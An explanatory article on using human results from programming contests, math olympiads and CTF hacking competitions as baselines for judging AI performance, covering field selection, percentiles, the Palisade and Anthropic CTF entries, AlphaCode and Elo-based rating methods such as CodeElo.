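# Human results from large competitions as a baseline for judging AI performance

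## How competitions produce data on human performance

Programming contests, mathematical olympiads, hacking contests and forecasting tournaments give the same tasks to hundreds or thousands of people and record how everyone did. Researchers and AI companies use these results as a competition baseline, the human standard against which they judge an AI system's result. A bare count such as 20 tasks out of 62 means little to outsiders, but a place in the standings is, or at least seems, more informative because they can picture the competitors.

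*Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) claims that the best AI agent in a large hacking contest "outperforms 90% humans". The contest was Cyber Apocalypse, which the cybersecurity training company Hack The Box runs every year and which had a track for AI agents in March 2025. In this type of contest, called capture-the-flag (CTF), each challenge hides a string of characters, the flag, and a team solves the challenge by submitting it. The agent solved 20 of the 62 challenges and came 859th, with 8,129 human teams registered. Such claims have become common. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) reports that autonomous agents beat most of the human teams in another CTF and took second place overall.

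Interpreting the 90% figure requires knowing who the teams were, what they had to do to enter, and how many were seriously trying. Only 3,994 teams solved even one challenge, and the agent was in the top 21% of those. It also matters whether the 20 challenges the agent solved were the easy ones, whether the people and the agent had the same hours, tools and number of attempts, and whether some of the human teams used AI themselves. The answers depend on the kind of competition and on what its organisers record.

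### Open, qualified and invited fields

The people or teams who take part in a competition are its field, and the entry rule decides who they are.

Anyone with an account can enter contests on Codeforces, a popular programming competition site. In such contests, according to *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022), contestants usually get between five and ten problems and about three hours, and they send their programs to a server that runs each one against hidden tests. Wrong or slow submissions lower a contestant's rank. A round that Codeforces announced for September 2024 had six problems in two hours, and it counted towards the site's skill rating for everyone rated below 2100. The rounds draw very large fields, and many entrants solve few problems. Codeforces lists one contestant who solved a single problem in the Good Bye 2025 round and came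 15,569th.

Kaggle, a site for data-science contests, is open in much the same way, though its contests often last for months. Entrants submit predictions, which the site scores against data it has held back, and the popular contests draw thousands of teams. Large CTFs also tend to be open to anyone. The teams at Cyber Apocalypse had 18,369 players in total, from casual participants to professionals. Forecasting tournaments, in which people estimate the probabilities of future events and are scored once the outcomes are known, sometimes have an entry requirement. The Good Judgment Project required a university degree of the few thousand volunteers it recruited from 2011 onwards for a tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community.

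The participants in these competitions chose whether to enter, which tasks to try and when to stop, so they are not a random sample. This self-selection biases the results even when a competition is open to anyone.

Olympiads are more selective. The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for secondary-school students, admits national teams, which countries choose through their own contests. UOI's *International Olympiad 2026* (2026) and Zhong's *IOI 2026* (2026) both report 375 contestants from 92 countries at the August 2026 contest in Tashkent. Euronews' *From code to reasoning* (2026) gives 386 from 97, so even the size of a well-documented field can need checking. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) also admits national teams, of up to six contestants each, and New Zealand Maths Olympiad's *2026 IMO Results* (2026) reports 117 countries.

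The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) filters university teams through regional rounds. According to Li and colleagues, almost 60,000 students from more than 3,000 universities enter each year, and only a small fraction of them reach the World Finals. Qualification depends on more than a team's strength. Under ICPC Asia's *World Finals team selection rules from Asia Pacific (2021-2022 cycle)*, the regionals in Seoul, Taipei and Yokohama sent their highest-ranked universities, with one team each. A university's second team therefore could not advance, even if it had beaten every other university's first team. Hanoi and Jakarta could also give a place to a university from the host country, provided its team had finished in the top 10% of the regional.

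Some finals are open only to a handful of people invited by the organisers. AtCoder, a Japanese contest site, brings 12 contestants to Tokyo for the algorithm division of its World Tour Finals. For the 2026 final, it awarded points to the top 30 places in each of its 2025 Grand Contests, from 100 for first place down to 1 for thirtieth, and invited the 12 people with the highest totals. AtCoder also ran *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm (Open Contest)*, a mirror of the final that anybody could enter. Two groups therefore attempted the same tasks, and a result that came last among the finalists could well have been near the top of the mirror.

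### Scores, solve rates and solve times

The most familiar record of a competition lists each entrant's score and rank. IMO's *Team Score Distribution* for 2026 gives each contestant's marks on the six problems, total, rank, percentile and award. One contestant with 26 points came 90th, ahead of 86.6% of the others, and took a silver medal. When everyone's results are listed this way, an evaluator has the full spread of human scores, called the reference distribution, and can place an AI system anywhere in it instead of comparing it with an average or a record score. The evaluator cannot tell from these results how hard each person tried or why someone scored low.

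Awards do not always match rank. In the same IMO table, a contestant with 13 points received nothing, while two with 12 received honourable mentions. The IMO gives an honourable mention to any contestant who wins no medal but gets full marks on at least one problem, and of these three, only the two with 12 points had done so.

Organisers can also add up the results by task, which yields a solve rate. IOI's *Tasks* gives the average score on each olympiad problem and the share of contestants who solved it completely. In 2025, 53 contestants fully solved the task Souvenirs, and nobody fully solved Migrations. Because IOI rules award partial credit for subtasks, the two measures can rank tasks differently. Contestants averaged 38 points out of 100 on Migrations but only 32 on Festival, which 14 of them fully solved, so Festival was harder by average score and Migrations was harder by solve rate.

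Evaluators can use solve rates to check whether an AI system fails on the same tasks as people. But solve rates don't distinguish a contestant who worked on a task for three hours without solving it from one who never opened it. They also measure difficulty only for the contestants who entered, so a task that few olympiad contestants solve may be routine for the AtCoder finalists. Codeforces therefore gives each problem a difficulty rating. *Assessing the Impact of Retrieval-Augmented Generation on Algorithmic Problem-Solving* (Baggio, Lunardi and colleagues, 2026) defines this as the rating of a contestant who would have a 50% chance of solving the problem.

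Solve times, recorded for each entrant and task, are the hardest data to interpret. Hack The Box starts a clock when a participant first downloads a challenge's files or starts its server, stops it when the participant submits the flag, and uses the median time as a measure of difficulty. Petrov and Volkov used such times to estimate a 50% time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that an AI system completes half the time. The estimate was about one hour for the agents at Cyber Apocalypse. This measure is very useful because hours of human work are meaningful outside the contest, but the clock keeps running while a participant sleeps or works on another challenge. If a participant gives up, their solve time is censored, meaning that an evaluator knows only that it is longer than the time already spent. A median that includes only the people who finished will therefore tend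 to make a task look quicker than it was for everyone who tried it.

Programming sites usually measure time from the start of the contest rather than time spent on each problem. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* breaks ties by how long after the start a contestant reached their current score, plus five minutes for every incorrect attempt. A solution submitted in minute 90 may therefore have taken 90 minutes of work, or only 15 if the contestant spent the earlier time on another problem.

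### Ranks, scores and percentiles

An entrant's rank depends on how the other entrants did, so it can be a poor guide to how many tasks the entrant solved. In AI vs. Humans, a smaller CTF that Petrov and Volkov organised with Hack The Box, four AI agents each solved 19 of 20 challenges but finished 20th, 21st, 30th and 33rd, because teams with equal scores were ranked by speed. At Cyber Apocalypse, an agent that solved only 5 of the 62 challenges came 2,496th, ahead of roughly 69% of the registered teams.

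The closer together the human scores are, the more places a given gain in score is worth. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares the scores of several AI methods on ten past Kaggle contests with the human median and the medal thresholds. In a contest on detecting toxic comments, a score of 0.9807 earned no medal, while 0.9863, less than 0.006 higher, earned silver. In a contest on detecting insults, 0.8460 and 0.9135 both earned gold, although the gap between them was more than ten times as wide.

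The IOI sets its medal cut-offs from the distribution of results. At the 2025 olympiad, gold required at least 438.30 points out of 600, and exactly half of the contestants (165 of 330) received a gold, silver or bronze medal. "Gold-medal level" therefore refers to a rank among contestants, and the score needed to reach it changes with the tasks and the field.

Ranks also don't show the margin of victory. *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (The Decoder, 2026) reports that an OpenAI system won an exhibition match at the 2026 AtCoder final with all 8,300 available points, while the best human scored 4,300. The system would have had the same rank if it had won by one point.

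A percentile is the share of the field that a result beats, so a "top 5%" result beats about 95% of the field. The percentile therefore depends on who is counted in the field. In its review of 2017, Codeforces reported more than 600,000 registrations but only a little over 35,000 participants in rated events in the second half of the year. The 10,000th-best contestant of that half-year would have been ahead of about 71% of the active participants, but ahead of 98% of everyone who had ever registered if inactive accounts were ranked below active ones.

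The skill of the competitors matters as much as their number. The Decoder notes that OpenAI's system placed in the 49th percentile at the 2024 IOI, where every contestant had already won a place on a national team. The same percentile in an ordinary Codeforces round would be a much weaker result.

### From chess ratings to AlphaCode

People rated machines on human scales long before language models existed. The physicist Arpad Elo devised a rating system for chess players that the US Chess Federation adopted in 1960 and the international federation in 1970. An Elo rating estimates a player's skill, and the gap between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other. In 1967 Mac Hack, a program from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, entered chess tournaments against people and received a rating the same way a new human player would. Programming sites later adopted the idea,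 and Codeforces uses a system similar to Elo's.

The landmark in programming is AlphaCode, a system from the AI company DeepMind. Li and colleagues simulated its entry in the ten Codeforces contests of December 2021 that had more than 5,000 participants. This was a replay, in which evaluators test a system on a contest's tasks and place it in the existing human standings, rather than entering it live. For each problem, AlphaCode generated a very large number of candidate programs, discarded those that failed the example tests in the problem statement, grouped the rest by behaviour and submitted at most ten. Its average placement was in the top 54.3%, slightly below the middle of the field, and its placements in individual contests ranged from the top 20.9% to the top 73.9%. Li and colleagues also had to estimate how much time to count against the system. Its average placement was in the top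 48.4% under the most favourable assumptions and the top 77.2% under the least favourable.

Li and colleagues converted the system's contest results into an estimated Codeforces rating of 1238, higher than the ratings of 72% of users who had entered a contest in the previous six months. The system was therefore better than nearly three quarters of recent users, but a little worse than the typical entrant in a contest. Li and colleagues suggest that the two comparisons differ because stronger competitors enter more often, and so make up a larger share of the entrants in any one contest than of all recent users. They also point out that people who enter such contests are a self-selected subset of programmers, and neither figure corrects for this.

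Evaluators take different approaches to competition results. Some use the open field's results as they are, because they think no better human reference is available at a similar price. Others convert results to the contestants' rating scale, as Li and colleagues did, and hope to compare systems that attempted different problems. Others prefer to recruit a panel, a comparison group that the evaluators choose and usually pay, because they do not trust a self-selected group. The same evaluator might reasonably want an open field for a hacking contest and a recruited panel for a task that nobody does for fun.

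## The view that open competitions are the best human reference available

Petrov and Volkov of Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, make the fullest case for using everyone who enters an open competition as the human baseline. They argue that hacking contests already draw thousands of human competitors, so evaluators don't have to recruit them. They add that an AI track in such a contest attracts outside developers, who may get more out of a model than the evaluator's own staff would. They tried this at two events in March 2025. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was also entering contests around the same time, for some of the same reasons.

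### What an open field offers

The most obvious attraction of open competitions is that they cost less per participant than hiring professionals. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, recruited ten security professionals to look for weaknesses in a university's computer network. They paid each a flat $2,000 and asked for at least ten hours of work. At that rate, the whole $7,500 prize pool of Palisade's first event would have paid for fewer than four professionals, and the 18,369 players at Cyber Apocalypse would have cost nearly $37 million.

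Other paid studies are small too. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of AI systems' judgement in experimental research, relied on 24 experts. The evaluators paid them to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the field first, and only two people attempted some tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) offered professionals bonuses for finishing and for beating each other's times, and kept 286 successful attempts out of roughly 460. Besides fees, *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) mentions ethics approval, recruitment and coordination, which make human studies far slower than running a model on a fixed set of questions. In a contest, people have already signed up, and the leaderboard and prizes give them a reason to try.

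An open contest is cheap for the evaluator mainly because other people provide the materials and labor. Hack The Box provided the challenges for Palisade's first event and data for the analysis, and the contestants gave their time for nothing or for the chance of a prize. But the evaluator knows less about the participants than in a study of recruited professionals. Lin and colleagues knew their professionals' qualifications and recorded their screens, and all ten found at least one critical vulnerability. The many teams that solved nothing at Cyber Apocalypse may never have tried.

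Organisers also write new tasks for each event. A language model may have seen the solutions to older tasks in its training data, and if it has, a correct answer is weak evidence of its ability. Anthropic's *Claude is competitive with humans in (some) cyber competitions* (2025) gives the use of new tasks as one reason for entering. Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (2025) likewise argue in *GPT-5 at CTFs* that new challenges rule out memorisation.

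New challenges rule out memorised answers, but not familiarity with the type of problem. Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026), an account by a security firm that took part in a San Francisco contest, points out that past contestants have published many solutions and that easier challenges are often minor variations on old ones. Familiarity also helps people. When Petrov and Volkov asked the fastest human teams how they had kept up with the AI agents, the teams credited years of practice and knowledge of the standard techniques. But a model may have read far more published solutions than any contestant, so the advantage probably isn't equal.

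Scoring a contest like this requires no judge, since a flag is either right or wrong. Lin and colleagues describe the quality of a penetration test (an authorised attempt to break into a system) as inherently subjective, and they had to devise a scale that added points for technical complexity to points for severity. The participant who finished fourth on this scale would have come first on severity alone. A contest avoids this problem only by using tasks with a single checkable answer. As Include Security notes, much of a professional tester's work is deciding whether a finding is real and explaining why it matters, and a CTF doesn't measure either.

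Finally, Petrov and Volkov think a ranking among human teams is easier for policymakers to interpret than a benchmark score, and more relevant to policy. *Position* (2025), a paper on human baselines in AI evaluation, also argues that policymakers need such baselines, but finds that existing methods are not rigorous or well documented enough to measure differences between people and AI reliably.

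Competition results are easy for everyone to understand, but they are also easy to overstate. Reworr and colleagues write in their introduction that AI now outperforms "93% of human experts" in elite contests. The figure comes from a single qualifying round and compares AI with the 368 teams that solved at least one challenge. Some of those teams were among the best in the world, but solving one challenge doesn't make a team expert.

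### AI vs. Humans

Palisade's first event ran for 48 hours on 14–16 March 2025 and had 20 challenges. Of the 403 teams that registered, 158 solved at least one challenge. Six of these were AI teams. Palisade was one of the six and ran two agents, so there were seven agents in all.

The organisers wanted to make it as easy as possible for AI developers to take part, so they chose only cryptography and reverse engineering (working out how a program behaves without its source code), because contestants could solve such challenges entirely on their own computers. To set the difficulty, they tested React&Plan, an agent that Palisade had built earlier, on older tasks in the Hack The Box style, and aimed for AI to be able to solve about half of the new challenges. These choices are sensible for a pilot, but they mean that the standings cover only two kinds of task, which the organisers picked partly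 because agents could attempt them.

The challenges were easier for AI than the organisers had intended. React&Plan itself solved 14 of the 20, and four of the seven agents solved 19. The table shows their results at both events. Claude Code is Anthropic's general coding agent, which Palisade used almost unmodified, with a prompt for solving CTF challenges.

| Agent | Entered by | AI vs. Humans (20 tasks) | Cyber Apocalypse (62 tasks) |
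|---|---|---|---|
| CAI | Security company | 19 solved, 20th | 20 solved, 859th |
| Claude Code | Palisade | 19 solved, 21st | 5 solved, 2,496th |
| FCT | Frontier AI lab | 19 solved, 30th | Did not enter |
| Imperturbable | Individual | 19 solved, 33rd | Did not enter |
| Cyagent | Researchers | 18 solved, 34th | Did not enter |
| Project S1ngularity | Individual | 14 solved, 65th | Did not enter |
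| React&Plan | Palisade | 14 solved, 66th | 2 solved, 3,199th |
| Aider | Palisade | Did not enter | 3 solved, 2,953rd |

According to Hack The Box's *AI vs Human* (2025), 19 human teams solved all 20 challenges. The best agent placed 20th, ahead of every human team that missed a challenge. The one challenge that no agent solved was also the hardest for people, and Anthropic reports that only about 14% of the participating human teams solved it. Because so many agents solved all but one challenge, the event could not show which agent was the most capable or whether any of them could have solved much harder tasks.

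The published accounts differ slightly on how many AI teams took part and how well they did. Hack The Box and Anthropic both count eight teams, while Petrov and Volkov list seven agents. Hack The Box says that five teams solved 19 challenges, while Petrov and Volkov list four. The differences are too small to change the conclusion, but they are odd for an event that Hack The Box and Palisade ran together.

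### Cyber Apocalypse

A week later, on 21–26 March, Palisade hosted an AI track at Cyber Apocalypse, a much larger contest whose challenges covered a wider range of skills. Palisade invited the AI teams from the first event, but only the makers of CAI accepted. Palisade also entered three agents of its own.

CAI did best, and its 859th place is the basis of the 90% claim. The other three agents did badly. Claude Code, which had come 21st the week before, solved only 5 challenges.

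Petrov and Volkov blame the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools and returns their results. Palisade's harness could not interact with external machines, which about two thirds of the challenges required. The first event was designed to avoid this problem. The harness can't be the whole explanation, however, because roughly 20 challenges needed no external machine and Claude Code solved at most 5 of those. Presumably many of the others were harder than the challenges in the first event, or belonged to categories that the first event had left out.

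CAI's rank is misleading for a different reason. Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, write that they stopped the agent after three hours, when it was in 22nd place, and that it finished 859th because the human teams carried on. They developed CAI at Alias Robotics, so they have an interest in a flattering account. CAI also might not have kept its place, since many teams may have barely begun after three hours. But three hours of a contest lasting several days is a poor basis for estimating what the agent could do. An evaluator who relies on outside developers can't make them keep their agents running.

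The agents left most of the challenges in the harder set unsolved, which let Petrov and Volkov compare solved and unsolved challenges and estimate the one-hour time horizon.

### Competition as a way to draw out AI performance

Petrov and Volkov's second argument is that a single team often does poorly at elicitation, the work of getting the best performance out of a model on a given task, and then wrongly reports that the model lacks an ability. Meta originally reported success rates of 5% and 24% on two groups of tasks in CyberSecEval 2, its set of security tests. Project Zero, Google's security research team, raised them to 100% and 76% with simple changes to the agent. On InterCode-CTF, a set of hacking tasks, earlier researchers had reported success rates of up to 40% with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Palisade reached 92% with the same model after five weeks of work.

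If one team's assumptions can hide so much, it makes sense to let many teams try, with a prize for the best result. Hundreds of CTFs take place every year, and Petrov and Volkov suggest that government agencies could add AI tracks to them, which would need only prize money and some coordination. The two precedents don't quite show that a competition is necessary, because in both cases a single later team made the improvement.

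The contests provide mixed evidence for open entry. CAI's developers spent about 500 hours on their agent and Imperturbable's spent 17, yet both solved 19 challenges in the first event. So did Claude Code, which Palisade had hardly modified, so Palisade could have matched the outsiders' number of solved challenges alone. At Cyber Apocalypse, the outside agent solved 20 challenges and Palisade's best solved 5. This is much better evidence for open entry, because Palisade's harness had a weakness that CAI's lacked, and Palisade would have reported only a quarter of the outside agent's result if it had run the evaluation alone.

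An open competition shows what AI can do only if good developers enter. Palisade invited nine startups that build hacking agents, three research groups and two frontier AI labs. It expected the startups to welcome the publicity, but none accepted and most did not reply. Petrov and Volkov guess that the startups already had enough customers or had other ways to prove themselves. The prize money can't have been much of an incentive either, since CAI won $750 for finishing first among the AI teams. One research group and one lab agreed to take part, and CAI's developers and three individuals approached Palisade without an invitation. The AI entrants were therefore self-selected, as the human entrants were.

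Crowdsourcing also makes the comparison lopsided, because it compares the best AI agent with the whole human field. Petrov and Volkov's claim about beating 90% of humans refers to one of four agents. The median rank of the four at Cyber Apocalypse was around 2,700th, ahead of about two thirds of the registered teams. Using the best agent instead of the median made less difference in the first event, where the median of the seven agents came 33rd out of 403.

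Part of the best agent's lead may be luck. Suppose several agents are equally good and their scores differ only by chance, following a normal distribution. The best of four will then score about one standard deviation above their true level on average, and the best of seven about 1.35. More entrants therefore raise the top score on average, even if none of them has a better agent.

How much this matters depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Petrov and Volkov want to know how much damage a motivated attacker could do with AI. Such an attacker can also try several agents and keep whatever works, so the best result is a better guide than the average, although the attacker won't always know in advance which agent to use. The median is more useful for estimating how well a typical user's agent would do.

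One remedy is to treat both sides alike. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared AI agents with human experts on AI research tasks by taking the best of several attempts from each side and giving both the same total time. With a total of two hours per task, the best agents of the time scored four times as high as the experts. The experts were narrowly ahead at eight hours and scored twice as high as the agents at 32 hours. Contest organisers can't control everyone's hours, but an evaluator can at least compare the best agent with the best human team and the median agent with the median team. The best human teams were ahead in both of Palisade's events.

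### Claude in student and professional contests

Anthropic entered Claude in seven contests between February and June 2025. It wanted to try Claude on new tasks, compare it with people ranging from high-school students to professional researchers, and see how well it worked for days at a time. A contest is too short for anyone to improve the model partway through, so Anthropic regards the result as an honest snapshot of Claude's abilities. Two of the seven were rounds of the Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition (CCDC), in which students protect a network while the organisers attack it. Anthropic was interested in how Claude would respond there to opponents who adapt.

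| Contest (2025) | Claude's place | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| CCDC Western qualifier, 8 February | 10th of 28 | No set tasks |
| PicoCTF, 7–17 March | 297th of 10,460 | 32 of 41 |
| AI vs. Humans, 14–16 March | 30th of 161 | 19 of 20 |
| CCDC Western regional, 28 March | 6th of 9 | No set tasks |
| PlaidCTF, 4 April | No place given | None |
| DEF CON qualifier, 12–14 April | No place given | None |
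| Airbnb's invitational, 24–26 June | 39th of about 180 | 15 of 30 |

Claude's results varied far more between contests than any change in Claude over five months could explain. In March it placed in the top 3% of PicoCTF, which is aimed at high-school students, and in April it solved nothing in two of the hardest professional contests. About 70% of the teams at PlaidCTF also solved nothing, so Claude's score there doesn't distinguish it from most of the human field. The two defence contests are even weaker comparisons, because the attackers went easier on Claude in the first and it had fewer devices to protect in the second.

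The length of a contest also affected Claude's ranking. At the Airbnb event, an invitational for technology companies, Claude solved 13 challenges in the first hour and was in 4th place. It solved only two more over the next two days and dropped to 39th. If the contest had lasted one hour, Claude would have looked like one of the strongest entrants.

In AI vs. Humans, Claude lost places because the Anthropic researcher responsible for launching it was moving into a new apartment and started it 32 minutes late. Ties in that contest went to the faster team. Anthropic later adjusted Claude's times for the late start and calculated that it would have come 22nd of 161 instead of 30th, and first among the AI teams instead of fourth.

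The adjustment is reasonable as a measure of speed, because the other teams would probably have worked at the same pace either way. It is weaker as a contest result, because other entrants had their own interruptions, and CAI's developers say they too paused their agent, after three hours. The recalculated rank also doesn't fit the standings that Petrov and Volkov published, which place CAI 20th. An entrant that beat every AI team should have come 20th or higher. Whichever figure is right, Claude solved 19 challenges, and half an hour changed its rank by eight places.

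Anthropic learned things from these contests that a rank doesn't convey. At PicoCTF, Claude made its slowest progress while a researcher pasted challenges into the ordinary chat interface, and it did much better once it had access to a standard set of security tools. This is further evidence that results depend heavily on elicitation, even when the model's developer does the testing. In the regional defence contest, one server displayed an animated aquarium to anyone who logged in. The text pictures of fish filled Claude's context window, which holds everything the model can take into account at once. The system then summarised the contents for a fresh copy of Claude, but the goal of logging in was lost in the handover. An evaluator designing a test would be unlikely to anticipate this problem.

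### How AI entrants have done since

All of these results come from the first half of 2025 and are now well out of date. By November 2025, Reworr and colleagues had entered OpenAI's GPT-5 in three live contests, either by pasting the challenges into ChatGPT or by using OpenAI's coding agent. In the hardest, the qualifying round of ASIS CTF, it came 25th of 368 active teams, one place behind a team ranked third in the world. In the other two, it came 49th of 474 and 43rd of 518. It solved only ten challenges across the three contests, which suggests that most teams solved very few.

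AI entrants also began to win. *STRIATUM-CTF* (2026) reports that a team using an AI system of that name won a four-hour university contest in November 2025, with 215 points to the runner-up's 205. Only 22 teams solved anything, so this was a much smaller achievement than winning a major contest.

In the same month, Hack The Box ran NeuroGrid, which set AI and human teams the same 36 challenges. Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* counts 120 AI teams and 958 human teams that attempted at least one challenge. The best human team solved all 36, and the best AI team solved 32. People supervised the AI teams, so the results don't measure what the agents could do alone. NeuroGrid supports Petrov and Volkov's hope that open entry would catch on, since 156 AI teams registered, compared with six in Palisade's first event eight months earlier. One of the AI teams was a single developer, 0ca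 (2025), who reports in *Neurogrid CTF* that he came fifth among the AI entrants without solving any challenge himself.

Easier contests changed quickly after that. At the 2026 San Francisco contest that Include Security entered, 16 teams solved every challenge, whereas only one team had come close the year before. The top ten teams had automated the whole process. Include Security wrote in April 2026 that AI still couldn't solve most challenges at the hardest events on its own. The security company Tenzai made a stronger claim in March, saying that its autonomous system had beaten more than 99% of human participants across several contests (SecurityBrief UK, *AI agent from Tenzai ranks in top 1% of global CTFs*, 2026). Metz reports in *A hacking competition shows the power of China's approach to AI* that Tenzai then won a three-month contest to find vulnerabilities in the live networks of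 companies and government agencies.

Evidence gathered outside contests supports the same conclusion. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* finds that users without any expertise can now use AI agents to solve all of a set of hard CTF challenges that people struggled to solve in eight hours, even with help from August 2025 chatbots. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported in December that two OpenAI models took over a hardened simulated company network in every completed run of a UK AI Security Institute test.

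Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (2026) reports that 17 of the top 25 teams in Hack The Box's 2026 Global Cyber Skills Benchmark had AI agents. Entering an AI system in such a contest still gives an evaluator a large field at little cost, but the comparison is partly with other AI systems.

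## The view that AI should be placed on the contestants' rating scale

An entrant's place in a contest depends on who else entered and which tasks the organisers set. This is partly why Claude Code could drop from 21st to 2,496th between Palisade's two contests without becoming any worse. Medals have the same weakness. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small Nvidia model reached gold-medal level on the 2025 IOI tasks with 439.28 points, less than one point above the cut-off.

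Some evaluators therefore convert results to the rating scale that the contestants already use. *CodeElo* (Quan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) argues for this approach and sets out a complete method for Codeforces contests. A rating should adjust for the strength of the field, because beating strong contestants counts for more than beating weak ones. It should also adjust for the difficulty of the tasks, because everyone in a contest attempts the same ones, and a hard set lowers most contestants' scores without necessarily changing their ranking. An evaluator could then compare two systems that entered different contests. The method needs contestants who already have ratings, so it suits sites such as Codeforces and AtCoder better than a one-off event.

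### From a rating gap to a probability

Elo ratings rest on one formula. If two contestants have ratings a and b, the chance that the first finishes ahead of the second is

1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400))

Two contestants with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of finishing ahead of the other. A contestant rated 200 points higher finishes ahead about 76% of the time, one rated 400 points higher about 91% of the time, and one rated 800 points higher about 99% of the time. These chances depend only on the gap between the ratings, so a rating of 1900 can't be interpreted without knowing other people's ratings.

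In chess, the formula applies to a game between two players. A programming contest has thousands of entrants, so evaluators treat it as a set of matches, one between the AI system and each human contestant.

### Estimating a rating from a rank

Suppose the AI system's rating were r. The formula would then give each human contestant some chance of finishing ahead of it, and the sum of these chances is the number of people who should finish ahead on average:

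Σ 1 / (1 + 10^((r − rᵢ)/400))

Here rᵢ is the rating of contestant i, and the sum runs over the whole field. The evaluator counts how many people finished ahead of the AI and finds the value of r that makes the sum equal that number. The sum always falls as r rises, so a computer can find r by trying a value, checking whether it is too high or too low, and repeatedly halving the range that remains.

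In a hypothetical contest with 100 human entrants, 10 are rated 2400, 30 are rated 1800 and 60 are rated 1200. Twenty of them finish ahead of an AI system, which comes 21st of 101 and gets an estimated rating of about 1928. If the 60 lowest-rated people had not entered and the same 20 had still finished ahead, the estimate would be about 1906.

| Contestants | Chance that each finishes ahead of a system rated 1928 | Expected number ahead, full field, r = 1928 | Expected number ahead, without the 60 weakest, r = 1906 |
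|---|---|---|---|
| 10 rated 2400 | 94% | 9.4 | 9.4 |
| 30 rated 1800 | 32% | 9.7 | 10.6 |
| 60 rated 1200 | 1.5% | 0.9 | Absent |
| Total | | 20.0 | 20.0 |

Removing the 60 weak contestants changes the system's place from 21st of 101 to 21st of 41. The system beat 80% of the people in the full field but only 50% of those in the smaller one, although its performance was the same. Its rating, however, falls by only 22 points. Even this small drop occurs only because none of the 60 finished ahead of the system, when about one would have been expected to, and this slightly raised its rating in the full field. If one of them had been among the 20 people ahead, removing the group would have left 19 ahead and a rating of about 1930, almost exactly the original figure.

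Quan and colleagues set the sum equal to the system's rank rather than the number of people ahead of it, which is the rank minus one. In the example, using 21 instead of 20 lowers the rating by about 21 points. In a field of thousands the difference is negligible, except at the very top. If the system wins, nobody is ahead of it, and no finite rating makes the sum equal zero. Using the rank avoids this because the sum must then equal one. In the example, a winner would get a rating of about 2802.

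That number is somewhat suspect because this version of the method gives a winner a higher rating when the field is larger. If everyone in a field of N people has the same rating R, the winner gets R + 400 × log₁₀(N − 1). Winning against 101 people rated 1500 yields 2300, and winning against 1,001 of them yields 2700. It is reasonable to give more credit for beating more people, but neither result shows how much better than 1500 the winner was. The method works best for a system that finishes in the middle of the standings, with many people above and below it.

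### Estimating a rating from the problems solved

An evaluator can also ignore the standings and treat each problem as an opponent, using Codeforces' difficulty ratings. Under the Elo formula, a contestant rated r has a probability of 1 / (1 + 10^((d − r)/400)) of solving a problem rated d.

For any rating r, the evaluator multiplies together the chance of success on each problem the system solved and the chance of failure on each problem it didn't. The product, called the likelihood, is the probability of getting exactly these results at that rating. The evaluator then looks for the r that makes the likelihood largest.

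Suppose a system attempts six problems, rated 800, 1200, 1600, 2000, 2400 and 2800, and solves the three easiest. This result is most likely for a rating of 1800, which is also the rating at which a contestant would solve three of the six on average. Calculus shows that these two ratings always coincide. The calculation is therefore similar to the one based on ranks, but uses the expected number of solved problems instead of the expected number of people ahead.

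The estimate depends on how many problems the system solved, but not on which ones, so a system that solved only the three hardest would also get 1800. An evaluator could detect such an unusual result by checking its likelihood. At a rating of 1800, the ordinary result has a probability of about 54%, while solving only the three hardest has a probability of about one in two billion. Readers can't see this difference if the evaluator publishes only the rating.

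If the system solves all six problems, the likelihood keeps rising with r and has no peak, so evaluators add a prior, a judgement about which ratings were plausible before they saw any results. They multiply the likelihood by the prior and choose the most probable rating. With a bell-shaped prior centred on 1500 with a standard deviation of 300, the system that solved three problems gets about 1670 instead of 1800, and the one that solved all six gets about 2350. Doubling the standard deviation to 600 raises the second estimate to about 2790. The estimate for a system that solves every problem therefore depends more on the evaluator's assumptions than on the system, and fixing this requires harder problems.

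The main advantage of this method is flexibility. The evaluator can pool problems from many contests, leave some out, or rate a system on one type of problem at a time, as *LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) does with a Bayesian method. A drawback is that speed and failed attempts don't count toward the system's rating, although they affect the ranks of the human contestants from whom the difficulty ratings come.

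### The CodeElo protocol

Quan and colleagues, who work at the Chinese technology company Alibaba, estimate ratings from ranks. They first chose recent contests, to reduce the chance that models had seen the problems in training. Codeforces sorts its contests into divisions, from Division 1, the hardest, to Division 4, the easiest, and some rounds combine the first two. Most models could not solve even the simplest Division 1 problems, so Quan and colleagues left that division out. That left 54 contests held between May and November 2024, with 387 problems in total.

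Each model received every problem with the same instructions, which asked for a program in C++. A bot then submitted the programs to Codeforces. This matters because the site keeps its full tests secret and many problems accept more than one answer. Quan and colleagues checked 100 problems and found that 30 needed a special program to decide whether an answer was correct. Submitting to the site also meant that the models' programs ran under the same conditions as people's.

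A model could make up to eight attempts at each problem. As in a real contest, it lost points for every failed attempt before a successful one. It lost none for time, because Quan and colleagues assumed that a model would answer within the first minute. The limit of eight attempts probably lowers the ratings a little, since people may keep trying for longer. The lack of a time penalty raises them compared with those of human contestants, who lose points as time passes.

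Quan and colleagues then found where each model's score would have ranked among the human contestants' scores in each contest, and solved the equation for that contest. A model's final rating is the average over all 54 contests.

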